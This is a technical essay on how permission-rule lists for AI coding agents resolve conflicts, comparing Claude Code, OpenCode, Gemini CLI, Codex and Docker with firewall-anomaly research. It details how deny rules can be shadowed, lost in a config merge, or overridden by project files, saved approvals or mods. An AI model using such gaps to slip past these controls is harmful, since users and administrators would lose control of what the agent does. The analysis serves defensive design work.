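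This could mislead a program that checks rules for conflicts. Al-Shaer and colleagues define two rules as completely disjoint if, in every field, neither value equals or contains the other. R1 and R2 meet that definition. A checker that used this definition without first splitting the patterns would report no conflict between the two rules that determine whether the agent can delete files.

Splitting these patterns is harder than splitting port numbers. The user would need a pattern for names that begin with `files_` but don't end in `_delete`, and simple wildcards can't directly express that exclusion. The practical alternative is to replace R1's pattern with the exact names `files_read` and `files_write`. This removes the conflict, but R1 no longer covers tools the server adds later.

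Al-Shaer and colleagues also compare rules in pairs, but Cuppens and colleagues point out that several rules can together shadow another one even if none of them does so alone. In their example, the first rule accepts packets from addresses 10 to 50, the second accepts 40 to 90, and the third denies 30 to 80. The third rule never applies because the first two together cover its whole range. Their method takes each rule in turn and removes from later rules everything it already covers. If nothing is left of a rule, it was shadowed. The remaining rules don't overlap, so their order no longer matters. For the six tools in the running example, a list like that would have one rule for each tool, and every precedence method would give the same decisions.

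A checker's result also depends on whether it compares the rules' patterns or the tools they currently match. R1 and R2 are correlated as patterns, so a checker that compares patterns would give a warning. But among the six current tools, R2 matches only `files_delete`, which R1 also matches, so R1 completely shadows R2 under first match. A checker that uses the current tool list would therefore report a critical error. If the user later connects a calendar server that offers `calendar_delete`, R1 will no longer completely shadow R2.

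Neither kind of checker is always right. Suppose a first-match list allows each of the three file tools by its exact name and then denies `files_*`. The deny rule is shadowed for the current tools, but it is a sensible precaution because it will block any tool the files server adds. A checker that uses the current list shows what each rule does today, while one that compares patterns shows what the rule could do after the list changes.

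### Deny rules that no allow rule can hide

The five definitions assume first match, but they also work for the other methods if you list the rules in the order the gate effectively checks them. If that order starts with all the deny rules, no allow or ask rule can shadow a deny rule. R5, which did nothing at the end of a first-match list, then blocks `files_write` wherever it was written in the list.

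This helps people who are not security experts, because they can add a deny rule without reading the rest of the list and can't disable it by reordering the rules. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends the same principle for the whole program around a model, which should check prohibitions first and let nothing that runs later override a refusal.

Under Docker's order, shadowing can still happen in the other direction, with an allow rule shadowing an ask rule. This is harder to notice than R4 shadowing R1 under Claude Code's order, where the user at least sees the extra prompts. If the user added a rule that asks about `files_write`, R1 would override it and the agent would keep writing files without a prompt. Docker and Microsoft therefore prevent a badly written allow rule from overriding a deny rule, but not from overriding an ask rule.

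### Exceptions to a deny rule

A serious drawback of deny-first precedence is that nobody can make an exception to a deny rule. In an example from Anthropic, one rule denies every command of the program that controls Amazon's cloud services, and another allows a single command that only lists stored files. Claude Code blocks the listing command too, because a more specific allow rule doesn't override a deny rule. In a similar example from Docker, a user denies all commands that run with administrator rights and tries to allow one that refreshes the list of available software, but Docker's software still blocks it.

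The two deny-first orders also differ in which other exceptions they permit.

| Broad rule | Narrow exception | Deny, ask, allow | Deny, allow, ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow | ask | works | no effect |
| allow | deny | works | works |
| ask | allow | no effect | works |
| ask | deny | works | works |
| deny | allow | no effect | no effect |
| deny | ask | no effect | no effect |

With first match, last match or numbered priorities, all six exceptions work if the user puts the rules in the right order. OpenCode's default rules depend on this. Under Claude Code's order, the rule that requires approval for names containing `.env.` would also cover `.env.example`, so the exception for that template would have no effect.

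Users want exceptions to ask rules. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Permission Implicit Coverage (write_file overriding explicit read_file) & Endless Spinning UI Bug*, a user had set an agent to ask before writing to a certain path but allowed it to read there. The write rule also covered reading, so the agent asked every time it read a file. The user wanted the explicit read rule to take precedence.

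Exceptions to deny rules matter more. The person in the running example first asked the agent to clear old drafts out of a folder, and R2 refuses to let it. The obvious remedy is a new rule, R6, that allows `files_delete` for files in `drafts`. In a first-match list, the user could put R6 at the top, followed by R2 and then R1. The agent could then delete drafts and nothing else. In a deny-first gate, R6 has no effect, so the user has to change R2 instead:

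- The user can delete R2. Under Docker's order, R1 then lets the agent delete any file without a prompt. Under Claude Code's order, R4 makes it ask.
- The user can replace R2 with a separate deny rule for every folder except `drafts`. Any folder the user forgets, or creates next month, has no protection from R2's replacements.
- The user can turn R2 into an ask rule. Under Docker's order, R1 beats it and every deletion runs. Under Claude Code's order, the user gets a prompt for each deletion, including the drafts.

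A more careful user of Docker's software could delete R2, replace R1 with exact allow rules for `files_read` and `files_write`, and add R6. Deletions outside `drafts` would then match only R4. This is probably the best of the available lists, but the software would only prompt the user about those deletions, whereas R2 refused them. In each case, the user needed to loosen the rule for one folder and weakened protection for the others as well.

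### A test of two precedence methods

The best evidence about how people cope with conflicting rules comes from file permissions. In *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) compared Windows' method with one of their own. When a rule for a person conflicts with a rule for a group that person belongs to, Windows applies the deny rule. The researchers' method applies the more specific rule, which in this case is the one for the person. If neither rule is more specific, their method applies the deny rule.

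The researchers recruited 54 students from technical subjects, none of whom had worked as a system administrator, and asked them to manage the files of an imaginary music department. Eighteen used the new method and eighteen used the Windows method, both through the same grid showing who could open what. The other eighteen used Windows's own interface. The table shows the percentage of people in the two grid groups who completed each of four tasks correctly.

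| Task | Specific rule wins | Deny wins |
|---|---|---|
| Give Jana access to a file that one of her groups may not open | 89 | 11 |
| Do the same for Pablo without changing anyone else's access | 72 | 22 |
| Add Charles to a group that may not open some files, but keep his own access | 56 | 6 |
| Move Kent to a group that may not open some files, and end his own access | 50 | 88 |

In the first task, the natural solution is a rule that allows Jana to open the file. This works if the more specific rule takes precedence, but under the Windows method, her group's deny rule still blocks her. The only solutions then are to remove that rule or take Jana out of the group, and either could change permissions unrelated to the task. The user faced the same choice with R2.

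Across all six tasks compared, people using the new method got 70% right, against 42% for those using the Windows method with the same grid. The researchers balanced the tasks so that each method had the advantage in two, but they had no data on how often people face each kind of task. A company that mostly needs to take access away would have less reason to prefer the new method. The study measured whether people completed the task, not how much they loosened the rules if they couldn't. Reeder and colleagues suggest, citing an earlier study of theirs, that frustrated people may set looser policies than they need. This is plausible for agents' rules too, but file permissions are only indirect evidence.

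The last task in the table shows the main danger of letting specific rules win. The department had demoted Kent from teaching assistant to student. His old personal permission to open the gradebook was more specific than the deny rule for students, so it stayed in force until somebody noticed and removed it.

If specific rules won, agents would run into Kent's problem often, because permission prompts create narrow allow rules. When a user chooses "don't ask again" in Claude Code, the program may save a rule for that kind of command. A forgotten approval from months ago would then override a broad deny rule the user wrote today. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists an old "always allow" overriding a newer deny as one way permission systems go wrong. In Copilot CLI and OpenCode, deny rules override saved approvals, even though OpenCode's written rules use last match.

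Specificity is also harder to define for tool patterns than for people and groups. `files_delete` is more specific than `*_delete`, but neither `files_*` nor `*_delete` is more specific than the other. In that case the researchers' method would default to deny and block `files_delete`, as R2's author intended. It would also apply R1 over R4 for `files_read`, so it would give the intended decisions for the three calls in the earlier table without any reordering of the rules. R6 would also work, because a rule about one tool in one folder is narrower than R2.

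As a compromise, OpenCode allows exceptions in its ordinary rules and adds a separate list of policies that can only deny. The policies apply after the ordinary rules, so no exception can override them. A user could put R2 and R6 among the ordinary rules and keep the policies for actions that should never happen, such as deleting the company's accounts. The user has to decide in advance which prohibitions will never need an exception, but can make that choice separately for each rule.

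Claude Code's sandbox, unlike its permission rules, also has lists that permit exceptions. According to a guide from the University of Vermont, if the sandbox's settings both allow and deny reading the same path, the allow setting takes precedence. In the permission rules, deny takes precedence, so a user who expects the sandbox to work the same way could believe that a file is off limits when the agent's shell commands can read it.

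## When several rule files and gates apply

So far, R1 to R4 have been one user's rules in one file. In a company, rules from an administrator, the project's folder and the current session (such as options the user typed when starting the agent) may also apply to the same call. After the agent's program lets the call through, a gateway or the tool's own server may check it again.

Products combine these rules in two ways. A program can merge the files into one list and make a single decision, using one of the precedence methods for a single list, or the call can pass through several gates in turn, each with its own list. The call then runs only if every gate permits it, so an allow rule at one gate can't override a deny rule at another. In a merged list, an allow rule from one file can sometimes override a deny rule from another, depending on how the program merges the files.

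### A merge that lost a deny rule

OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so the order of the rules matters. Its older format stored rules in a JSON object, with patterns as keys and decisions as values. When there were two files, OpenCode merged their objects key by key. In a merge like this, if both files contain the same pattern, the later file's decision usually replaces the earlier one, but the pattern keeps its original place in the list.

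Suppose the user's rule file requires approval for every tool except the file tools, which it allows. A project's rule file loads later and denies everything except reading.

| Place | The two files in the order written | After the merge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ask `*` (user) | deny `*` |
| 2 | allow `files_*` (user) | allow `files_*` |
| 3 | deny `*` (project) | allow `files_read` |
| 4 | allow `files_read` (project) | |

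In the order written, the last rule that matches `files_delete` is the project's `deny *`, so the gate refuses the call. The merge puts that rule before the user's `allow files_*`, which it should override. The allow rule is now the last match, so the agent can delete files without a prompt. The deny rule still blocks `mail_send`, `web_fetch` and `run_script`, so anyone who tested the project's file with one of those would conclude that it worked.

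In *fix: preserve permission ordering by accepting a layered array*, project contributor asuffield (2026) traced the defect to this kind of merging and proposed a remedy, which OpenCode's maintainers accepted on May 12, 2026. The program now keeps each file's rules as a separate layer, turns each layer into a list, and joins the lists. According to a review comment on the change, however, the program still used the old merging method for a user's global settings, which can be in up to three files.

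OpenCode's second version stores the rules in an array instead. This is a better fix because the JSON standard defines objects as unordered and arrays as ordered. An array can also contain the same pattern twice, so the merge doesn't overwrite earlier rules.

### Whose file goes last

Even if a program keeps the rules in order, its designers must choose whose rules come last. According to OpenCode's *Config*, the program applies the user's global file first and then the project's files, from the outermost folder to the innermost. When the last matching rule wins, a project's allow rule therefore overrides the user's deny rule. This suits users who want different settings for each project, but it also lets a project downloaded from a stranger allow tools that the user has blocked.

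Administrators have a similar problem, because any file that loads after theirs can override their deny rules. In December 2025, Mishkun (2025) proposed that OpenCode merge a managed settings file last, which an administrator would install on the machine. OpenCode now applies such a file, under a different name, after the user's and the project's files. On a Mac, settings from the company's device-management software override even the administrator's file.

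An administrator's deny rule may be overridden even if the administrator's file loads last. OpenCode adds the rules for a particular agent after all the general rules, so a project's allow rule for one agent would come after the administrator's general deny rule. A helper agent also uses its own permissions, which may allow actions that the main agent's don't. OpenCode warns that settings alone can't stop users from adding agents, MCP servers or plugins, and tells administrators to enforce restrictions with policies.

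Policies run after the ordinary rules and can only deny, so they work like a second gate inside the same program. They also reverse the order of the files. According to OpenCode's *Policies*, a project's statements come first and the administrator's come last, with the user's global file and the company's online workspace in between. A design specification for OpenCode that doc.haus reproduces explains that a repository shouldn't be able to silently re-enable something the user has denied everywhere. An allow statement in a policy can only cancel an earlier policy denial, which leaves the decision to the ordinary rules.

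OpenCode fetches the workspace's policies about once a minute. If it can't reach the workspace, it keeps the last policies it fetched, but it clears them if the user disconnects. It drops any statement that fails validation, logs a warning and applies the rest. A deny statement with a mistake in it may therefore go unenforced until somebody reads the log.

### Gemini CLI's tiers

Gemini CLI gives each source of rules a tier and combines the tier with the number that the author gave the rule:

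final priority = tier + (rule's priority ÷ 1000)

A rule's score is its tier plus its priority divided by 1,000, and the matching rule with the highest score applies. The tiers are 1 for built-in defaults, 2 for extensions, 3 for the project, 4 for the user and 5 for the administrator. Priority can't exceed 999, so a rule can never outscore one from a higher tier. Suppose a user denies `files_delete` with priority 999 and an administrator allows `files_*` with the lowest priority, 0. The user's rule scores 4.999 and the administrator's scores 5.000, so the agent can delete files.

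Google has renumbered the tiers as it added more. Its older documentation has only three, with the user at 2 and the administrator at 3. The worked examples in the current version still use out-of-date numbers, and score a user's rule of priority 100 as 3.100, when the table gives 4.100. The examples still put the tiers in the right order.

The project tier has no effect. An earlier version of Google's documentation listed it without marking it as disabled, so a team could have followed the instructions and shared a file of deny rules that did nothing. In August 2026, Google still described the tier as non-functional.

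If a project's deny rule doesn't take effect, what happens to the call depends on the other rules. By default, Gemini CLI asks the user before it uses a tool that writes files or runs commands. It generally allows read-only tools without a prompt, so losing a rule against reading would leave no protection. In the mode that approves every tool, it wouldn't ask about either kind of call.

Gemini CLI ignores even the policies in the standard administrator folder if ordinary users have permission to write there. This check stops them from adding an allow rule that would override the rules of every other tier. But if an administrator sets the folder's permissions wrongly, the program also discards the genuine deny rules.

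### Deny rules that hold across files

Claude Code avoids most of these questions by checking the deny rules from every file before any ask or allow rule. If either the user's or the project's rules deny a call, it is blocked even if the other's allow it. According to Anthropic, command-line options can add to an administrator's deny rules but can't remove them.

Codex works similarly. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* includes a sample administrator rule that requires approval for three common command shells. Codex applies the strictest matching decision, so a user's own allow rule shouldn't remove the approval prompt.

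The table compares what happens to a user's deny rule when somebody else's file allows the same call.

| Rules | If the project allows the call | If the administrator allows the call |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, ordinary rules | the deny rule loses | the deny rule loses |
| OpenCode, policies | the deny rule holds | the deny rule loses |
| Gemini CLI | the deny rule holds | the deny rule loses |
| Claude Code | the deny rule holds | the deny rule holds |

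The methods in the middle two rows suit a company that wants to guarantee a tool works on every machine, but employees can't rely on their own prohibitions. Claude Code's method enforces everyone's prohibitions, including mistaken ones. With this method, the project's file in the two-file example would be useless, because `deny *` would also block `files_read`.

Claude Code allows exceptions to deny rules for file paths. A pattern that begins with an exclamation mark exempts files from the rules before it, so a list can deny every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`. The exemption applies only to rules from the same source, so a project can't exempt a file from the administrator's list.

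A path rule can also change meaning when someone copies it to another file. In a project's settings, a rule that denies reading `/secrets/**` covers the `secrets` folder of that project. In the user's personal settings, the same text covers a `secrets` folder inside Claude Code's configuration folder, so copying the rule there would not protect the `secrets` folder in any of the user's projects.

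A deny rule works only if Claude Code loads the file that contains it. An administrator can make the managed settings the only source of permission rules, as a sample file from Anthropic does, and the user's own deny rules then stop applying. Companies can deliver managed settings in several ways, such as a file on each machine or a download from a server. If a machine receives them from more than one source, Claude Code uses only one by default, according to Anthropic's *managed settings*. If a security team uses one method and the IT department uses another, one department's deny rules may have no effect until somebody turns on the option to combine the sources.

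A deny rule can also fail when two programs share a settings file but use different names for the same tool. The command-line and desktop versions of Snowflake's agent CoCo use the same format for managed settings, but Snowflake's *Managed settings* lists the tool that runs database queries as `sql_execute` in the command-line version and `snowflake_sql_execute` in the desktop version. A rule that denies only one of these exact names doesn't block the tool in the other version.

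### Extensions that can overrule a deny rule

Claude Code users can add their own checks with hooks, which are scripts that run before a tool call and can block it, require a prompt or approve it. A hook's approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule, so a call must pass both the hook and the rules.

Mods are different. Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* describes them as add-ons that can add panels, commands and rules about tool calls. A mod that handles permission checks gives its answer after the hooks have run, and whether its approval can defeat a deny rule depends on the user's account and machine:

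| Setup | A call that a deny rule refuses | A call that an ask rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings on the machine, or a session that uses a Team or Enterprise login | stays refused, unless the organisation changes this | still prompts |
| Neither | runs if the mod approves it | runs without a prompt if the mod approves it |

A session that uses an API key doesn't count as using a Team or Enterprise login, even if the machine has one stored. In auto mode, a call that the mod approves usually also skips the classifier. In plan mode, a mod can approve only reading.

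Anthropic writes that no level can allow a tool that another level denies, but "level" here means settings files and command-line options. For a person with an individual plan and no managed settings, R2 is only as reliable as the mods they have installed. The risk is limited, because the user has to install the mod and the agent's model can't override the rule by itself. But someone who installs a mod for a display panel may not realise that a mod can also approve deletions.

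### Anomalies between two gates

When a call passes through two gates in turn, the first may block a call the second would permit, or permit one the second blocks. Al-Shaer and colleagues worked out the possibilities for two firewalls on the same route, the upstream one being nearer the sender and the other downstream. A rule at one firewall can relate to a rule at the other in six ways, and the two rules' decisions can combine in four. Of the 24 resulting cases, 15 are anomalies, which fall into four groups.

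| Anomaly | What happens |
|---|---|
| Shadowing | The upstream firewall blocks traffic that the downstream one accepts |
| Spuriousness | The upstream firewall accepts traffic that the downstream one blocks |
| Redundancy | The downstream firewall has a deny rule for traffic that the upstream one already blocks |
| Correlation | Each rule covers some traffic that the other doesn't, and some that both do |

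Correlation is an anomaly here even when both rules accept traffic. Suppose an agent's gate allows only file tools in the `drafts` folder, and a company's gateway allows only `files_write`, in any folder. Only calls to `files_write` in `drafts` get through both, which is less than either rule allows on its own.

The gate in the user's program is upstream of the agent's gateway, which is downstream. Suppose the file and mail tools in the running example are on servers behind a company gateway, while `run_script` is part of the agent's own program. The user's rules are R1 to R4, and the gateway blocks only `mail_send`.

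| Call | User's gate | Gateway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `files_read` | allow | permit | runs |
| `files_delete` | deny | would permit | refused (shadowing) |
| `mail_send` | ask | block | refused, even if the user approves it (spuriousness) |
| `run_script` | ask | not on the route | runs if the user approves it |

Shadowing can be a fault in a firewall network because someone downstream may be waiting for the blocked traffic. With agents' tool rules, it is mostly harmless. If a company permits deletion and one user forbids it, the company needn't object. The agent gets an error, and the user can find the rule that caused it.

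Spuriousness matters more. Al-Shaer and colleagues object to it because it lets unwanted traffic cross part of the network, which makes the network more vulnerable to flooding attacks. An agent's refused calls use little capacity, but by the time the gateway blocks a call to `mail_send`, the full text of the message has already left the user's computer. If an outside company runs the gateway, that company may have received the contents of `salaries.txt`. The user has also had to respond to a prompt for a call that could never succeed.

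People make these mistakes often. Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write rules for a single firewall, which took about 40, and for a network with three firewalls, which took about 90. The researchers then counted anomalies as a share of all the rules.

| Experience | One firewall | Three firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

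These figures include redundant rules, which are often harmless, so they overstate the number of security holes. The differences between experience levels are also rough because there were only 12 people. Still, the rate of anomalies rose in every group when the rules had to work across several firewalls. Rules for agents may have the same problem, since an agent's user and a company's gateway team may never have spoken to each other.

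### When a second gate helps

To avoid anomalies, Al-Shaer and colleagues put an accept rule in every firewall on the route but a deny rule only in the one nearest the sender. The advice on accept rules also applies to agents, since a new tool works only if every gate on its route permits it. But putting a deny rule only in the gate nearest the sender is poor advice for agents, because that gate is on the user's own machine, where a bad merge can lose the rule or a mod can override it. A gateway may also receive calls from other agents whose users never wrote the rule.

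Suppose the company adds its own rule at the gateway to deny `*_delete`. The rule is redundant by the firewall definition, because R2 already blocks the same calls. But the gateway still stops `files_delete` if the faulty merge in the two-file example lets it through.

The company's rule doesn't help if the maker of the files server renames the tool to `files_remove`. Neither rule matches the new name, so the call passes both gates. Both rules also miss `files_write`. The chance that a forbidden call gets past both gates is:

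P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two gates each miss one forbidden call in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, one forbidden call in a hundred gets through both. If both gates rely on the same pattern and miss only calls whose names don't match it, the second gate misses every call the first one missed, so one in ten still gets through. Real pairs will usually be somewhere in between, since some misses come from misleading names and others from lost or overruled rules.

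A second gate reduces the first kind of miss only if it uses different information. For example, the gateway could check which file a request would change, or match the server's original tool names while the user's gate matches the renamed ones. The security company NeuralTrust sells two checks for Claude Code that use different information. According to NeuralTrust's *claude code*, one screens requests to the model across a whole organisation, and the other is a plugin on each machine that controls the agent's actions and can ask the user. The two checks report different application names to NeuralTrust's service, so the company tells customers to write separate policies for each. If a customer wrote a policy for only one name, only one of the two installed checks would apply it.

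The gateway can't stop `run_script` from deleting a local file, whatever information it uses, because the call never leaves the user's machine.

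## How people write rule lists and how the lists can be checked

Companies rarely let outsiders see their firewall rules, because an attacker could use them to find gaps. The best evidence about how well people write these rules comes from two published surveys by Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University who cofounded AlgoSec, which sells firewall-auditing software. The surveys covered rule sets from organisations that wanted an audit.

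### Two surveys of firewalls

In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2004) examined 37 Check Point firewall rule sets from 2000 and 2001. He looked for 12 kinds of error, such as letting people manage the firewall over an unencrypted connection. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls. One firewall had a single error, and the rest had more.

Wool's second survey, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), covered 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 for Check Point firewalls and 30 for Cisco's. This time he looked for 36 kinds of error that could occur in either make.

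| Error | Share of firewalls |
|---|---|
| More than 256 inside addresses can send mail straight to the internet | over 80% |
| A rule allows any service to any destination | over 60% |
| Inside computers can use peer-to-peer file sharing | over 60% |
| Mail from outside can reach more than 256 addresses | over 45% |
| Microsoft file-sharing services can come in from outside | 42% |

Wool chose 256 because he didn't know which machines were mail servers. Few networks have hundreds of mail servers, so a rule that lets mail reach more than 256 addresses is almost certainly too broad. He counted only violations of general security guidelines and didn't ask the owners what they wanted their firewalls to do. A firewall could avoid all 36 errors and still let in something its owner meant to block.

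In the first survey, firewalls with newer software had fewer errors, averaging 7.17 compared with 9.63 for older software. Check Point had improved its default settings, which could have removed five errors, but customers who upgraded kept their old settings. In the second survey, all 36 errors depended on rules that people had written themselves, and the newer versions did no better. Better defaults seem to help people who start with a new configuration, but they don't improve the rules people write themselves.

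The data are more than twenty years old, and the sample was not random. Wool acknowledges that organisations willing to pay for audit software may have unusually complex or badly configured firewalls. He also had a commercial interest in the result.

Later evidence is thinner. Network Computing's *Half Of Firewall Rules Configured Improperly, Survey Says* (2011) reports a survey of 100 network administrators by Tufin, another company in the same business. About 85% said that half of their rule changes later needed fixing because they were set up improperly. The survey measured administrators' impressions of their changes, so the headline about half of all rules overstates the result. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) analyses a single firewall at a university research group in Munich, which had about 2,983 rules in November 2013. The part of the policy for just one service, used for remote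 login, was reduced to 24 groups of addresses with 496 permissions to connect, which is still a lot for a person to keep in mind.

### Longer lists and more errors

Wool also tested whether complicated rule sets have more errors. For Check Point firewalls, he measured complexity like this:

complexity = (rules × interfaces) + objects

An interface is the firewall's connection to one network, and an object is a named set of addresses that rules can refer to. He multiplied the first two numbers because a Cisco firewall has a separate rule list for each interface, and he wanted comparable figures for both makes. The number of errors then roughly followed this formula:

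errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(complexity) − 10

The median Check Point figures were 79 rules, 4 interfaces and 572 objects. A firewall with these median values would have a complexity of 79 × 4 + 572 = 888, for which the formula gives about 14 of the 36 possible errors. A firewall ten times as complex would have about 22. Individual firewalls vary a lot, though. At a complexity of 888, Wool's lines one standard deviation below and above the fit are at about 8 and 21 errors.

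The correlation doesn't necessarily mean that people write worse rules when the list is long. Wool counted each kind of error once per firewall, however many rules contained it, so a longer list has more chances to include each kind. If every rule has a probability *p* of containing a particular error, independently of the others, the probability that a list of *n* rules contains it at least once is:

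1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each rule independently has a 1% chance (*p*) of being wrong, the chance that a list contains at least one bad rule is about 10% for ten rules and 63% for a hundred, even if the author is equally careful throughout. It hardly matters to the owner whether a bad rule comes from carelessness or from the length of the list, because an attacker may need only one.

Short lists can also contain many errors. In the first survey, two of the simplest rule sets had at least six of the 12 errors. Wool still recommends keeping lists small, for example by installing a separate firewall for a new group of machines instead of adding rules to the main one. The equivalent for agents would be several agents, each with a few tools and a short list, but if those agents can ask one another for help, information can leak through the requests.

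### How agents' lists grow

Firewall lists tend to grow because adding a rule is safer for the person responsible than removing one. Basile and Lioy (2015), in *Analysis of Application-Layer Filtering Policies with application to HTTP*, found no published statistics on this, but the security managers they talked to all described the same habit. People leave a list alone until it causes a problem, then add a specific rule to fix the problem without touching the old rules, especially those a previous manager wrote.

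Agents' lists can grow with even less thought, because users can add rules from a permission prompt. When a Codex user adds a command to the allowlist from the terminal interface, the program saves a rule in the user's home folder and skips the prompt in future. Codex may also propose a rule, whose pattern OpenAI advises users to review carefully before accepting. When deciding, the user sees one command and one proposed rule, but not the rest of the list.

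Suppose the user in the running example approves a message to a supplier and chooses "don't ask again". The program then saves R7: allow `mail_send`. The gate checks allow rules before ask rules, so it now applies R7 to every `mail_send` call before it reaches R3. The user wanted to stop being asked about one supplier, but the agent can now write to anyone without asking.

Wool's results give reason to suspect that longer agent lists contain more errors, but his formula doesn't work for these lists. The lists that Chen and Lin collected from GitHub have about eight rules on average, and Wool's formula gives a negative number of errors for any complexity below about 18. Shared projects are also a poor place to look for saved approvals, since Codex, for example, saves them in a personal file. Lists that grow by accident may therefore be much longer than those researchers can easily collect.

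### Checking a list with sets

A person who reads a list one rule at a time can easily miss that one rule keeps another from taking effect. *FIREMAN*, by Yuan, Mai and colleagues, gives an example in which a firewall's first rule accepts all outgoing traffic from a company's network, and the second denies traffic to a port that the MyDoom computer worm used as a back door. The second rule is correct by itself, but the firewall applies the first rule that matches, so the worm's traffic gets through.

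Testing the firewall with sample packets might not reveal this, because there are far too many possible packets to try. FIREMAN, a program from 2006, instead works out the set of packets that each rule matches. It goes through the list in order and keeps track of which packets earlier rules have already accepted or denied. For each rule, it compares the packets the rule matches with those that remain undecided:

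- If all of them are undecided, the rule does what it appears to do.
- If none are, the rule has no effect, so it is shadowed or redundant.
- If only some are, the rule overlaps with earlier ones, which may be deliberate.

The same method works for tools. The table shows it applied to R1 to R4 under a first-match gate, with the six tools in place of packets.

| Rule | Tools it matches | Tools still undecided before it | Result |
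|---|---|---|---|
| R1: allow `files_*` | the three file tools | all six | decides all three |
| R2: deny `*_delete` | `files_delete` | `mail_send`, `web_fetch`, `run_script` | shadowed |
| R3: ask `mail_send` | `mail_send` | `mail_send`, `web_fetch`, `run_script` | decides it |
| R4: ask `*` | all six | `web_fetch`, `run_script` | decides these two |

If the program goes through the rules in the order the running example's gate actually uses, R2 comes first and works. If R7 is added, the program reports that R3 is shadowed.

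A table can list six tools, but a firewall rule may match billions of packets. FIREMAN therefore stores sets of packets as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions about the bits in a packet's header. More than 16 million internet addresses begin with 128, and they all share the same first eight bits, so eight questions describe the whole set. Adding the addresses that begin with 192 reduces the number of questions to seven, because 128 and 192 differ only in the second bit, which no longer needs checking. FIREMAN can also combine and compare sets without listing their members. It checked a list of 800 rules in under three seconds, and the time grows in proportion to the length of the list.

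Yuan and colleagues prove that FIREMAN finds every anomaly of the kinds they define and reports no false ones, but an anomaly can be deliberate. They ran the program on three real firewalls with 249, 94 and 36 rules, and it reported 16 overlaps between rules with different decisions, all in the longest list. The administrator had allowed network diagnostic messages to four machines, blocked two types of message to the networks around them, and allowed the rest. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the administrator probably intended this. A checker for agents' rules would produce similar warnings about every deliberate exception, and people who approve nearly every prompt may well ignore them.

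### Showing which rules conflict

A warning is more useful if it identifies all the rules involved. In *Detecting and Resolving Firewall Policy Anomalies* (2012), Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni object that FIREMAN compares a rule only with the ones before it and can't identify exactly which of them cause the problem. Their program, FAME, divides all possible packets into segments. Two packets are in the same segment only if exactly the same rules match them.

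The six tools in the running example form four segments. `files_read` and `files_write` match R1 and R4. `files_delete` matches R1, R2 and R4. `mail_send` matches R3 and R4, while `web_fetch` and `run_script` match only R4. The rules disagree only in the first two segments, so precedence matters only there. A user could answer one question about each of these two, "What should happen here?", without thinking about the order of the rules.

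FAME then searches for an order that produces the chosen decisions under first match, though sometimes no order produces all of them. Because *n* rules have *n*! possible orders, FAME tries every order only for small groups of conflicting rules and uses a faster, approximate method for larger ones. On a set of real policies, mostly from universities, the existing order gave the desired decision for an average of 63% of conflicts, compared with 92% for FAME's order.

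FAME set many of the desired decisions automatically, using a score for how vulnerable the machines behind the firewall were, so those figures don't mean that 37% of the conflicts were mistakes. It denied traffic if the risk was high, allowed it if the risk was low, and left only the middle range to an administrator. Allowing low-risk traffic when rules conflict keeps a network running, but for an agent it could mean overriding a deny rule that the user wrote for a reason the program has no information about.

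Al-Shaer and colleagues deliberately left corrections to the administrator. Their program found anomalies that people had missed when reading the rules of a university and several local companies. It also includes an editor that places each new rule after any narrower rules and before any broader ones, rejects it if it is redundant, and warns about conflicts. An agent's program could do a similar check when the user chooses "don't ask again". In the running example, it could point out, while the user still remembers why they clicked, that R7 would disable R3.

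### Patterns over text

Tool rules use text patterns, which are harder to compare than blocks of addresses. R1 and R2 overlap because both match `files_delete`, which begins with `files_` and ends with `_delete`. A simple program might look for the overlap by joining the two patterns into `files_*_delete`. That would match `files_old_delete` but miss `files_delete`, because the two patterns share its only underscore.

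Basile and Lioy solve this problem for Squid, a program that filters web requests partly by matching patterns against web addresses. They convert each pattern into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The text matches if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. To find where two patterns overlap, they combine the two automata into one that accepts a text only if both would. For R1 and R2, the combined automaton accepts `files_delete`. Automata can also represent "begins with `files_` but doesn't end with `_delete`", which a simple wildcard can't.

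With these sets, the program can test whether a rule *r* makes any difference. If M(*x*) is the set of rules that match a request *x*, the rule matters only if, for some *x*:

decision(M(*x*)) ≠ decision(M(*x*) without *r*)

This test doesn't assume that the first matching rule wins, so it would suit agent products, which use several methods to decide which rule takes precedence. In the original running example, R3 fails the test because it is redundant.

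Checking a list can take a lot of computation. If *n* numerical ranges overlap with a rule, they divide it into at most 2*n* parts that the program has to check, but *n* text patterns can divide it into 2ⁿ. With 20 overlapping conditions, ranges produce at most 40 parts, while patterns can produce more than a million. Real lists seem to be much easier to check. Among 15 Squid configurations with 20 to 50 rules each, Basile and Lioy found at most seven overlapping conditions on web addresses, and the worst case produced about a hundred parts. Companies would not share their larger lists, so Basile and Lioy had to invent some to test the program's speed. The slowest check took about ten minutes for one rule, which is acceptable for an occasional review but too slow to run whenever a user answers a prompt.

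Some overlaps in real Squid lists were accidents. Squid looks for `site1.com` anywhere in an address unless the author marks where it must end, so the pattern also matches `www.site1.commercial.site2.com`. Few people would think of that address while writing the rule, but a program that compares the patterns can produce it as an example.

### Conditions that a classifier decides

Automata can't compare conditions such as "this request is about mathematics", which a machine-learning model has to judge. In *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study such conditions in a semantic router, a program that sends each question to one of several language models according to its subject. In their example, a classifier scores a question about quantum tunnelling 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both scores exceed the threshold of 0.5,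 so both rules match, and the router picks the mathematics model because the mathematics rule has the higher priority.

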